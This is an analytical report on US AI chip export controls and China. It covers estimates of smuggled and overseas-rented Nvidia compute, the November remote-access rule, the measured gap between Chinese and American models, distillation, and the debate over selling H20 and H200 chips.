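In the cases that prosecutors and journalists have described, a company outside China buys servers from a legitimate supplier, and intermediaries pass them on to buyers in China. Chinese law doesn't forbid selling them there, so dealers can advertise them. Researchers can look for evidence of smuggling at the export end, in indictments and missing stock, and in the Chinese market, where reporters have asked dealers how much they sell.

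Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) used both kinds of evidence to estimate that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e had reached China this way by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000.

#### Known cases

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions adds up to about 282,000 H100e, and two cases account for nine-tenths of that total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers through a front company. The indictment states that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025 and alleges that the front company sent most of its orders there. Epoch AI counts this case as about 141,000 H100e.

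The other is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but when Nvidia catalogued Megaspeed's equipment, it found the equivalent of only about 86,000. Epoch AI lists the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100e, though its model includes the possibility that none of them reached China. US officials have confirmed a criminal investigation. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced the company's ownership and found that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. If the missing chips are in another foreign data centre that serves Chinese customers, they belong under rented chips, and China's total stays the same.

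Little of the trade appears in public records. C4ADS searched Chinese procurement notices over about six months and found 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, going to universities and research institutes. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in trade data for 2023 to 2025. Together, these sums are less than 1% of what prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

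Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers worth about $12 million in October 2026 and suspect that a syndicate was behind five attempted shipments, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). On 30 November the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre was one it had delivered to a Malaysian customer in late 2025. Gigabyte says it had the necessary permits and a signed promise not to resell to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026).

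#### From cases to a total

Epoch AI discounted the alleged diversions because courts haven't tested most of the allegations and some chips may never have arrived. It then scaled up the remainder, assuming that investigators have found about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate that draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. This gave a median estimate of 530,000 H100e.

If investigators found 25% of the trade, a total of 530,000 H100e means the known cases account for about 130,000, a little under half of what investigators allege. The same 130,000 would imply a total of 1.3 million if investigators had found only 10% of the trade, or about 165,000 if they had found 80%. Epoch AI considers both the 10% and 80% rates possible and sees no way to choose between them with confidence.

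For the Chinese market, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the sales of each. Reporters had counted 70 to 100 dealers in 2024, and Epoch AI assumed 20 to 200 for 2025, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After adding about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports, Epoch AI reached a median estimate of 700,000 chips. This is fairly close to the other estimate of 530,000, but the agreement is only modest support because the inputs are so uncertain and some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence.

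Other estimates partly build on one another. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and that these made up between 1% and 40% of the training compute China acquired that year. ChinaTalk extended this estimate to 2025, and Epoch AI borrowed its method for the Chinese market. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI differ mostly over which chips came in. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates 280,000 chips and ChinaTalk estimates 216,000. The gap is wider in computing power, at 480,000 H100 equivalents versus 312,000, because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips were Blackwells. A single case can change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100 equivalents before it added the Supermicro indictment.

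Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* cites Epoch AI for a figure of about two million chips smuggled in 2024 and 2025, which is above the top of Epoch AI's published range.

#### The gap in the customs records

China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to a September 2026 comparison by Epoch AI. Each shipment should appear in both countries' records. Exporters who break the rules have a reason to hide shipments from Malaysian officials, while importers have much less reason to hide them from Chinese officials. Epoch AI therefore considers the $3.2 billion gap consistent with smuggling on that scale.

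Some of the gap could have innocent explanations. Countries usually record imports by where the goods originate and exports by their last known destination, so a Malaysian server that reaches China through Singapore may appear in only one set of records. The records also don't show which servers contain AI chips. If they all did, $3.2 billion would buy about 180,000 H100e at the prices in the Supermicro case, and fewer if the customs values include a smuggler's mark-up. That would be over a quarter of Epoch AI's median, from a single country, though some of these chips may be the same ones as in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases.

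Rising prices suggest that smuggled chips have become harder to get. Epoch AI's report put resale prices in China at perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. This autumn a B300 rack that costs about $600,000 elsewhere reportedly sold there for $2.8 million, more than 4.5 times as much. Rising demand explains part of the increase, but Nvidia had also cut its list of authorised Asian buyers by more than half.

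### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies often rent chips abroad on long leases. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes contracts of five to seven years and a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s (about 37,000 H100e) at a Japanese provider. Jacobs, citing the Financial Times in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance began training their newest models abroad after the H20 restrictions of April 2025. DeepSeek could keep training in China because it had stockpiled Nvidia chips.

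Distance probably doesn't stop Chinese companies from using chips rented overseas for large training runs. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with each other, so if they're all in one building in Johor, the distance to Beijing hardly matters. ChinaTalk doubted in its April estimate that rented chips were much use for such runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has since found traces of Blackwell hardware in the published weights of leading models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. His method shows which chips did the training but not where they were, so it can't distinguish rented chips from smuggled ones.

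Operators seldom disclose their customers. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would answer. It therefore listed the known clusters, estimated a size range for each, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates upper and lower limits for these rentals. King starts with the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) sold from 2022 to 2025, then subtracts chips that went to China or to companies that don't rent them out, and chips set aside for the leading American labs. This leaves about 9 million H100e that Chinese customers could in principle rent. Press reports confirm rentals of about 670,000 H100e, and King thinks the true figure is probably near this lower limit.

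Construction in 2026 has added much more. Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk counts about 700,000 H100e added between January and October at sites that probably serve Chinese tenants in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and on the Indonesian island of Batam. Three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants. In its November model, ChinaTalk estimates that the rented chips in clusters large enough for frontier training, meaning more than 2,000 chips, total about 1.2 million H100e. That is a third of China's compute in such clusters. The share is this high because many of China's domestic chips are scattered over small sites.

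### Why one source says a sixth and another a third

Published shares for smuggled and rented chips differ partly because their authors divide by different totals.

| Estimate | Date | Total (H100e) | Rented | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | End of 2025 | About 2 million, in China only | Left out | About 33% |
| ChinaTalk | April 2026 | 2.8 million | 36% | 16% |
| Institute for Progress | Autumn 2026 | 4.6 million | 24% | 22% |
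| ChinaTalk, new model | November 2026 | About 6 million (implied) | About 20% | Not given |

ChinaTalk estimates that smuggled chips provide computing power equivalent to 452,000 H100s, or 16% of its April total for China. Excluding rented chips, as Epoch AI does, raises the share to 25%, and also using Epoch AI's smuggling estimate of 660,000 raises it to 33%. So about half the difference between 16% and 33% comes from what the two groups count as China's compute, and the other half from their different estimates of smuggling.

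Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* gives the Institute for Progress's shares, and ServerNews gives its total. If both refer to the same stock, smuggled chips come to about 1 million H100e. That is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 at the end of 2025 if smuggling this year has run at nearly its 2025 pace.

The growth of the total also makes rough sense. ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100e, the 1.1 million that Chinese designers should produce this year and the 700,000 new ones in Johor and Batam add up to 4.6 million. The exact match is partly luck, since the sum counts a full year of Chinese production but leaves out any chips smuggled in 2026.

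ChinaTalk's newest total is harder to reconcile with the others. If 1.2 million rented H100e are a fifth of the supply, the total is about 6 million, more than double the April figure. Known additions can't explain that increase in seven months, so much of it must come from the change of model. In the week of the November rule, ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* still put the rented share at two-fifths.

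Chinese sources use a different unit, the exaflop, which is a million trillion operations a second. The research firm IDC and the server maker Inspur expect China's AI computing power to reach 2,576.5 exaflops in 2026, according to Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. That equals about 2.6 million H100s if these are 16-bit operations, or about 1.3 million if they are 8-bit. The Global Times does not give the bit length, so the figure is a poor check on the others.

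### A forecast for 2026 and what happened

The mix of computing power China adds in a year also differs from the mix it already has, and the additions changed sharply in 2026. Erich Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS smuggling estimate, forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected legally imported H200s to make up about 60% of that, Huawei's Ascends 25%, and smuggled chips most of the rest. His forecast excluded rented chips.

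One B300 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, so Grunewald's forecast comes to roughly 800,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), including 480,000 from H200s and 200,000 from Huawei. Epoch AI's current estimate for Huawei alone is 880,000, more than he expected from all the channels combined. He expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei, but the company partly worked around it. His H200 forecast was too high because, although Washington issued the licences as he expected, Beijing kept most of the chips out. Chinese companies made up part of the shortfall by renting more computing power abroad, the channel that the November rule restricts.

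### How much the November rule puts at risk

Rented chips now make up about a fifth to a quarter of China's AI compute, or 1.0 to 1.2 million H100e. The future supply is larger. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected the rented stock to reach 2.8 million H100e by the end of 2027, out of a Chinese total of 8.8 million. This matches the one-third share for that date reported by Singh, in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Taking those projections as the baseline, the loss depends on how much of the renting the rule prevents:

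| Share of renting stopped | Loss by end of 2027 (H100e) | China's remaining total |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.7 million | 8.1 million |
| 50% | 1.4 million | 7.4 million |
| 90% | 2.5 million | 6.3 million |

The baseline is also uncertain. If the Institute's projection is off by as much as ChinaTalk's April range allows, stopping half the renting could reduce China's computing power by 0.8 million to 2.5 million H100e.

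ChinaTalk calculates that each 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule blocks would set back China's frontier compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. Its headline figure of six months therefore corresponds to blocking roughly half, which seems a sensible middle guess. The rule as written covers nearly all the large clusters that Chinese firms are known to rent, but it could fall short in several ways.

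The exemption for recommender systems could matter most. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one company with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. ByteDance runs very large recommender systems. If BIS accepted that most of the chips it rents run these systems, a large part of the compute in Johor would be exempt from the rule.

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, expects Chinese firms to shift their rentals to northern Virginia, where the rule doesn't apply. Industry insiders told the Wall Street Journal that Chinese companies were already exploring data centres in the US and Europe through local entities without obvious ties to China, but that clusters big enough to train new models would be hard to find. Ownership can be hard to see even in Nvidia's own sales network, where CBS News and C4ADS found that two of its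 American partners, RiCloud AI and Aivres, belong to Chinese companies.

The new licence requirement should reduce chip smuggling through Malaysia, but McGuire expects smugglers to move to countries that the rule doesn't name.

Suppliers seem to be taking the rule seriously in its first weeks. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, and some distributors refuse to sell to anyone who rents to any Chinese firm. Moonshot gave up a $150 million lease in Indonesia. Oracle had cancelled a reported lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent before the rule came out. Daniel Nishball of SemiAnalysis expects the rule to end most remote access by Chinese labs.

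Whether existing rentals can continue after the February deadline depends on BIS, which has published no criteria for granting licences. When ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, nearly as much compute as everything Chinese firms now rent, BIS returned the applications without a decision. But the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, has also been accused of stalling earlier action against diversion. A week after the rule came out, President Trump successfully pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive. Huang had lobbied for looser controls and had resigned over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. ChinaTalk regards enforcement as an open question.

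## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The case for the controls is that a lab with fewer chips must train smaller models or take longer to train them. Its researchers can also test fewer ideas before the main training run, and it has fewer chips to serve users after release. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

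If the argument holds, Chinese labs should be rationing chips and paying above-market prices for more. The American lead in compute has grown since 2024, so the labs' models should also be falling further behind. There is plenty of evidence of rationing, but the models have not clearly fallen further behind.

### Short of chips

The November rule on remote access drew unusually open complaints. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, warned on an 18 November earnings call that a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. Alibaba's chief executive said the next day that the company might scale back its long-term data centre target. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips that would have served ByteDance from Malaysia. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, has pushed back its release calendar, according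 to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

These are mostly warnings and changes of plan, and it is too early to tell whether any model has been delayed. Companies also have a reason to blame Washington for delays they would have had anyway. The evidence from before the rule is better. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said their research had repeatedly slowed over the past year, partly because they lacked compute, according to a Wall Street Journal article in the Hindustan Times. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers soon after it released its Kimi K3 model in July, and in October it apologised for limiting usage after an update. Since mid-November DeepSeek has limited the length of documents its chatbot will read, to free chips for training.

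Rationing alone is limited evidence that the controls have slowed Chinese AI, because American companies are short of chips too. Amazon doesn't expect to meet all its cloud customers' demand this year or next, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Chinese buyers differ more in the prices they pay. Smuggled Blackwell racks sell for more than four times the usual price. Nvidia took 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, even though Beijing restricted imports of Nvidia chips for part of that year.

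Some of this reflects a shortage of all chips, not only a preference for Nvidia's. Benjamin Ho of Maybank told The Straits Times that DeepSeek and other buyers wait more than a year for the latest domestic chips, and one of Huawei's 384-chip CloudMatrix systems costs about $8 million. He expects start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most from the new rule, because they would have to rent from rivals that own data centres.

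### The gap in months

Researchers usually measure the gap by how long ago the best American models scored what the best Chinese models score now. *How far behind are open models?* points out that this measure is backward-looking and doesn't predict when a Chinese lab will match today's best American model.

Since 2023, every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. For 2026, Epoch AI compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. This is a fair proxy for the gap between China and the United States because most leading Chinese labs publish their weights. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a shrinking gap, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight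 AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla did too.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was further behind and that the gap was widening. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also administers the chip controls through BIS, so the department has an interest in finding a wide gap. But Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian researcher, got similar results by separating public tests, whose questions anyone can read, from private ones. The American lead was nearly twice as long on the private tests, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. Ihle thinks Chinese labs may tune their models to the public questions, possibly without meaning to.

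| Measurement | Period | Chinese or open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| Ihle, public tests | Before June 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Ihle, private tests | Before June 2026 | 8–10 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | July 2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
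| Mozilla | September 2026 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models | Since January 2026 | 4 months on average |

The measured gap between Chinese and American models depends a lot on the test. In August, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 both scored 60 on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind Claude Opus 5, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. By late November, the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. In between, Artificial Analysis had rebuilt the index so that labs can't train on most of the test, as PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* explains. Newer American models account for part of the wider gap, and the harder test probably accounts for much of the rest.

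The gap looks even smaller in percentages. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model on the LiveBench test trailed US rivals by 15% early in the year, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4, which means DeepSeek missed 18.9 points and Anthropic missed 16.6, a difference of 14%. When the best models all score near the top of a scale, a gap of a few points can represent months of progress.

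ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put the overall gap between American and Chinese AI at six to seven months in December, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found the same gap in hacking skills. Six to seven months is about the average since 2023. The gap may have narrowed in the summer and widened again in the autumn, but no index measured it the same way throughout. The American lead in compute grew over the same period, which is evidence against any simple link between chips and model quality.

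### Nvidia's traces in Chinese models

Chinese labs may have kept up by training on chips that the controls were supposed to deny them. The best evidence is a study of Blackwell traces by Will DePue's research group, Unemployment Labs, which revised its report on 12 November.

Before training starts, a lab fills a model's weights with random numbers. On Nvidia chips, software usually generates them from a starting value called a seed and divides the work among the chip's cores, so their order in the weights depends on how many cores the chip has. Hopper chips such as the H100 have 132, and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Training alters most of the numbers, but some survive almost intact. The group searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the surviving numbers.

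Six models from four companies matched Blackwell: DeepSeek's V4 Flash and V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, MiniMax-M3 and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash. The method also gave the right answer for each of 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. In a test on real chips, a B300 reproduced 461 of 469 selected rows of V4 Flash's weights, 445 of them exact to the last bit, while an H100 could not, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

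This is strong evidence about which chips generated the models' starting values but weaker evidence about which chips trained them, because a lab could start a model on one system and train it on another. The group says the traces support, "without proving", the inference that Blackwells did the training, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*. The traces also don't show whether the chips were rented or smuggled. By mid-November no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. In July the White House adviser Michael Kratsios made a more specific accusation, that Moonshot had obtained Blackwell servers and used others in Thailand, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*.

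If the traces mean what they seem to, the quality of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 is poor evidence that China can do without the best chips. But Blackwells can't fully explain the quality of Chinese models, because the newest models the group examined from Zhipu, Alibaba and Tencent show only Hopper traces, and Zhipu's models are among China's best. Hopper chips include both the H800, which was once legal in China, and the banned H100, and the method can't distinguish between them.

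### Training on Ascend

Huawei's Ascend chips are less proven in training than in inference. DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Ascend in 2025 and was later reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips for its next model, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded open models in May 2026 and found only one notable lab, Zhipu, that disclosed training on Ascend. Others may have done so without disclosing it.

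DeepSeek is training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in the Hindustan Times. They say that if V5 succeeds mainly on Huawei's hardware, it will show that Chinese chips can train a frontier model at scale. That would be a real change, because Ascend's software and reliability have so far been as much in doubt as its speed.

It wouldn't show that China has enough chips. Unemployment Labs estimates that Kimi K3 and V4 Pro each needed thousands of Blackwells for two to three months. Suppose a run takes 5,000. A B200 is about 4.5 times as fast on paper as an Ascend 950, so the same run would take

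5,000 × 4.5 = 22,500 Ascends,

or about 7% of the 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. V5 will probably need more than that, and Ascends may fall short of their paper speed, but China can clearly make enough chips for a final training run. The shortage hurts more in the experiments before the run and in serving users after it.

Chinese labs can use fewer of their own chips for inference by publishing their weights, since anyone who downloads a model runs it on their own hardware. That helps explain how a lab can stay close in quality while it turns away subscribers. But training now involves more inference. American labs spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and similar techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model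 attempts a problem repeatedly and learns from the attempts that work, so the chips spend much of their time generating text. A lab short of chips with good memory bandwidth is therefore slower at both training and inference.

### Distillation

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, but a lab can skip much of it through distillation. The lab sends millions of questions to a stronger model that has already had this training, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. In one published test, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics exam rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's largest model.

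Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The same month, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web. In talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique, Reuters reported. One US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people close to Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

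80,000 Hours cites an estimate that, judging by compute alone, China should be about 13 months behind, because the United States has roughly 16 times as much. It also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that distillation closes about half the gap, as much as quadrupling China's chips would. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely behind American labs. It counts distillation, published ideas, stolen secrets and the chance to skip methods that have already failed for others as benefits of following. These estimates are not independent, because both articles draw on the Institute's work.

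Distillation can therefore hide the effect of the controls, and it is also partly a response to them. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a former ByteDance researcher said that the chip shortage, along with poor training data, led some labs to copy Claude instead of building up their own infrastructure. The controls could have set Chinese labs back a great deal and still left a six-month gap, if copying made up for the loss.

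Copying may soon get harder. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, at a cost of perhaps 5–7% of its revenue, though it doubts the effect will last. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and favours strict chip controls, but its willingness to give up revenue suggests it believes its own claims.

### Money, efficiency and Beijing

Even without controls, many Chinese labs would buy fewer chips than their American rivals because they have less money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic. American firms also raise far more private AI investment, $285.9 billion in the latest Stanford AI Index, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). This gap matters much more for Zhipu or MiniMax than for giants like ByteDance and Alibaba.

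Beijing is responsible for some of the shortage. Reuters reported on 5 November that it had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting to enter from Hong Kong. These chips would have added about 600,000 H100 equivalents of computing capacity, roughly half of what Chinese firms rent abroad.

Chinese labs have also learned to do more with each chip. They lead the world in research on making models efficient, according to AI Under Heaven, which mentions DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention. This method compresses the stored results that a model rereads for every word it writes, which eases the memory bottleneck. Scarcity probably pushed Chinese labs towards such work, but DeepSeek publishes its methods, and American labs can apply them to many more chips.

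### A different race

Some analysts think the gap in months is the wrong measure. In The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, Bloomberg Intelligence argues that American labs use plentiful Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese firms take a leaner approach. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American labs with dozens of Chinese labs, each strong enough to change the cost of AI.

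Low prices help Chinese models compete despite the controls. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 cost less than a tenth as much as Anthropic's Fable 5. Kimi K3 ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a broad ranking of text models while costing 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Cloutier, Kan and colleagues think GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich (*Are Open Models Catching Up?*, 2026). For a customer with such work, a six-month lag may not matter, and controls on the best chips do little to keep a cheap, good model off the market.

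It is less clear that Chinese companies chose this race. Tencent and Alibaba complained when they lost access to rented Nvidia chips, and ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has told his AI lab not to distil other companies' models because copying would make it hard to overtake them. This suggests that these companies want to be at the frontier. Serving cheap models to millions of users also takes a lot of compute, and Bloomberg Intelligence expects China's AI industry to stay unprofitable until 2030. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that claims of a Chinese lead in other fields often mistake ambitions for achievements, and that China's biggest shortages are still in chips and memory.

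### Judging without a comparison

Nobody can observe a China that faced no controls, but the published estimates allow a rough guess at the effect. If 16 times the compute is worth 13 months and four times is worth half that, then

lag in months = 6.5 × log₄(ratio of compute).

China would have been about three months closer to the United States with twice as much compute, and six and a half months closer with four times as much. To double their stock, Chinese firms would have had to acquire another 4.6 million H100e by now. That is possible, since the two richest firms asked for 1.12 million H200s at once, but quadrupling it looks unlikely because the smaller labs earn so little. The controls have therefore probably set Chinese AI back about three months at the frontier, and perhaps less, because Chinese labs might have worked less hard on efficiency without them. The formula behind these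 estimates rests on a single line of research and could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

The same formula gives a modest answer for the November rule. If the rule stops half of the renting, China's stock at the end of 2027 falls from 8.8 million H100e to 7.4 million, which is worth

6.5 × log₄(8.8 ÷ 7.4) ≈ 0.8 months.

ChinaTalk's six-month estimate is much larger because it measures the delay in reaching a given amount of frontier compute, not the delay in models. The true effect on models should be somewhat above 0.8 months, since rented chips are concentrated in the large clusters that suit training. Even a two-month effect would be hard to detect when measurements of the gap differ by four months.

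If the gap does widen in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the controls contributed, because Anthropic's defences against distillation arrived in the same few months. ByteDance may help to separate the two effects. If its lab has kept to Zhang's ban, better defences at Anthropic should affect it little, but it depends heavily on chips rented in Malaysia. If its models fall behind American ones after February, when existing operators need licences, the loss of compute would be the likelier cause, unless BIS has let ByteDance keep those chips under the exemption for recommender systems.

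## Does selling American chips to China hold back its own chip industry?

The export controls may have delayed Chinese labs by a few months, but critics argue that they also hurt the United States. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, and its money and bug reports help Huawei improve its next chip. The critics want Washington to let China buy enough good chips to keep its companies buying from American suppliers. Washington has tried this twice, with the H20 in 2025 and the H200 in 2026. Neither attempt led to many sales, mainly because Beijing kept most of the chips out.

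### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued more often than anyone that selling American chips to China holds back its chip industry. On 1 December he told two House committees that restricting American suppliers could help companies such as Huawei develop competing technology, according to *Key takeaways from Huang's congressional testimony* (Ozimek, 2026). David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser in 2025, made a similar argument inside the administration.

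The argument depends on Chinese buyers preferring American chips when they can get them. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April that they would, because computing platforms are hard to leave. People change car brands easily, he said, but customers have stayed with the x86 and Arm processor designs for decades because switching takes so much time and effort, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang ‘nearly lost his composure’ when pressed*.

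The argument that American chip sales hold back China's chip industry also depends on each sale taking something from a Chinese chipmaker. The chipmaker loses the order and, less obviously, the user feedback that made Nvidia's software good and that Huawei still needs to improve its own.

Finally, the argument assumes that dependence gives Washington leverage. If Chinese AI runs on American chips, China risks losing its supply when the two governments fall out. Huang stresses a broader version of this point. He wants developers everywhere to build on American technology and fears that Chinese open-source models will end up running only on non-American hardware.

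Huang has a large financial stake in sales to China, which provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. He may still be right, and he hasn't changed his mind. *Jensen Huang’s defense of China under scrutiny after alleged spy affair* (Carbonaro, 2026) quotes an October interview in which he called the restrictions a mistake that is "hard to unwind".

### The case against

Opponents reply that Beijing will back its own chipmakers whatever Washington does. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, told The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, that keeping China dependent indefinitely "isn't realistic" after decades of Chinese industrial policy. In the same article, James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security predicted that China would probably build a fully domestic AI chip industry eventually. He sees the question as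 whether the United States equips China to compete in the meantime.

American chips would certainly help Chinese AI in the meantime, and the estimates differ mainly over how much. McGuire calculated that a hypothetical 3 million H200s sent in 2026 would give China more computing power that year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. The US government later allowed less than a third as many. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* (2026), a brief from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), put the legal maximum at about 890,000 chips and estimated that they would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its 2026 baseline.

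The IAPS percentage now looks too high. It implies a baseline of about 350,000 H100e, while Epoch AI's later estimates suggest that Chinese designers will produce about 1.1 million this year. An H200 counts as roughly one H100e, so 890,000 of them would add about 80% to that output. They would add only 19% to the 4.6 million H100e that Chinese companies own or rent. By the rough formula that links compute to the gap between Chinese and American models, this would bring China closer by

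6.5 × log₄(5.49 ÷ 4.6) ≈ 0.8 months.

McGuire's 3 million chips would have been worth about 2.4 months. Users would benefit sooner, since IAPS calculates that 100,000 H200s could in theory let DeepSeek serve more than 800 million people a month.

### The H20

The Trump administration halted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself three months later, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from AI chip sales to China.

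By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying, and in September it told them to stay away from Nvidia's AI chips. In October Huang said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. The zero can only refer to new sales then, because Nvidia still took 55% of the market over all of 2025.

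McGuire called China's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", because Chinese companies were so short of compute that any American chip would have helped them. If it was a tactic, it worked, since in December 2025 Trump approved the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Beijing's response to the H200 is therefore a good test of McGuire's explanation.

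### The terms for the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January. The rule covers chips that have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and that were already on sale in the United States when it came out. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too fast to qualify.

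The cap is half of what American customers have bought for use in the United States. BIS measures those purchases in total processing performance (TPP), from the product's launch to the date of the application. American buyers have largely moved on to newer chips, so the H200's cap can rise only slowly. The exporter must also show that the sale won't delay any American order for advanced chips or use factory capacity that American customers need.

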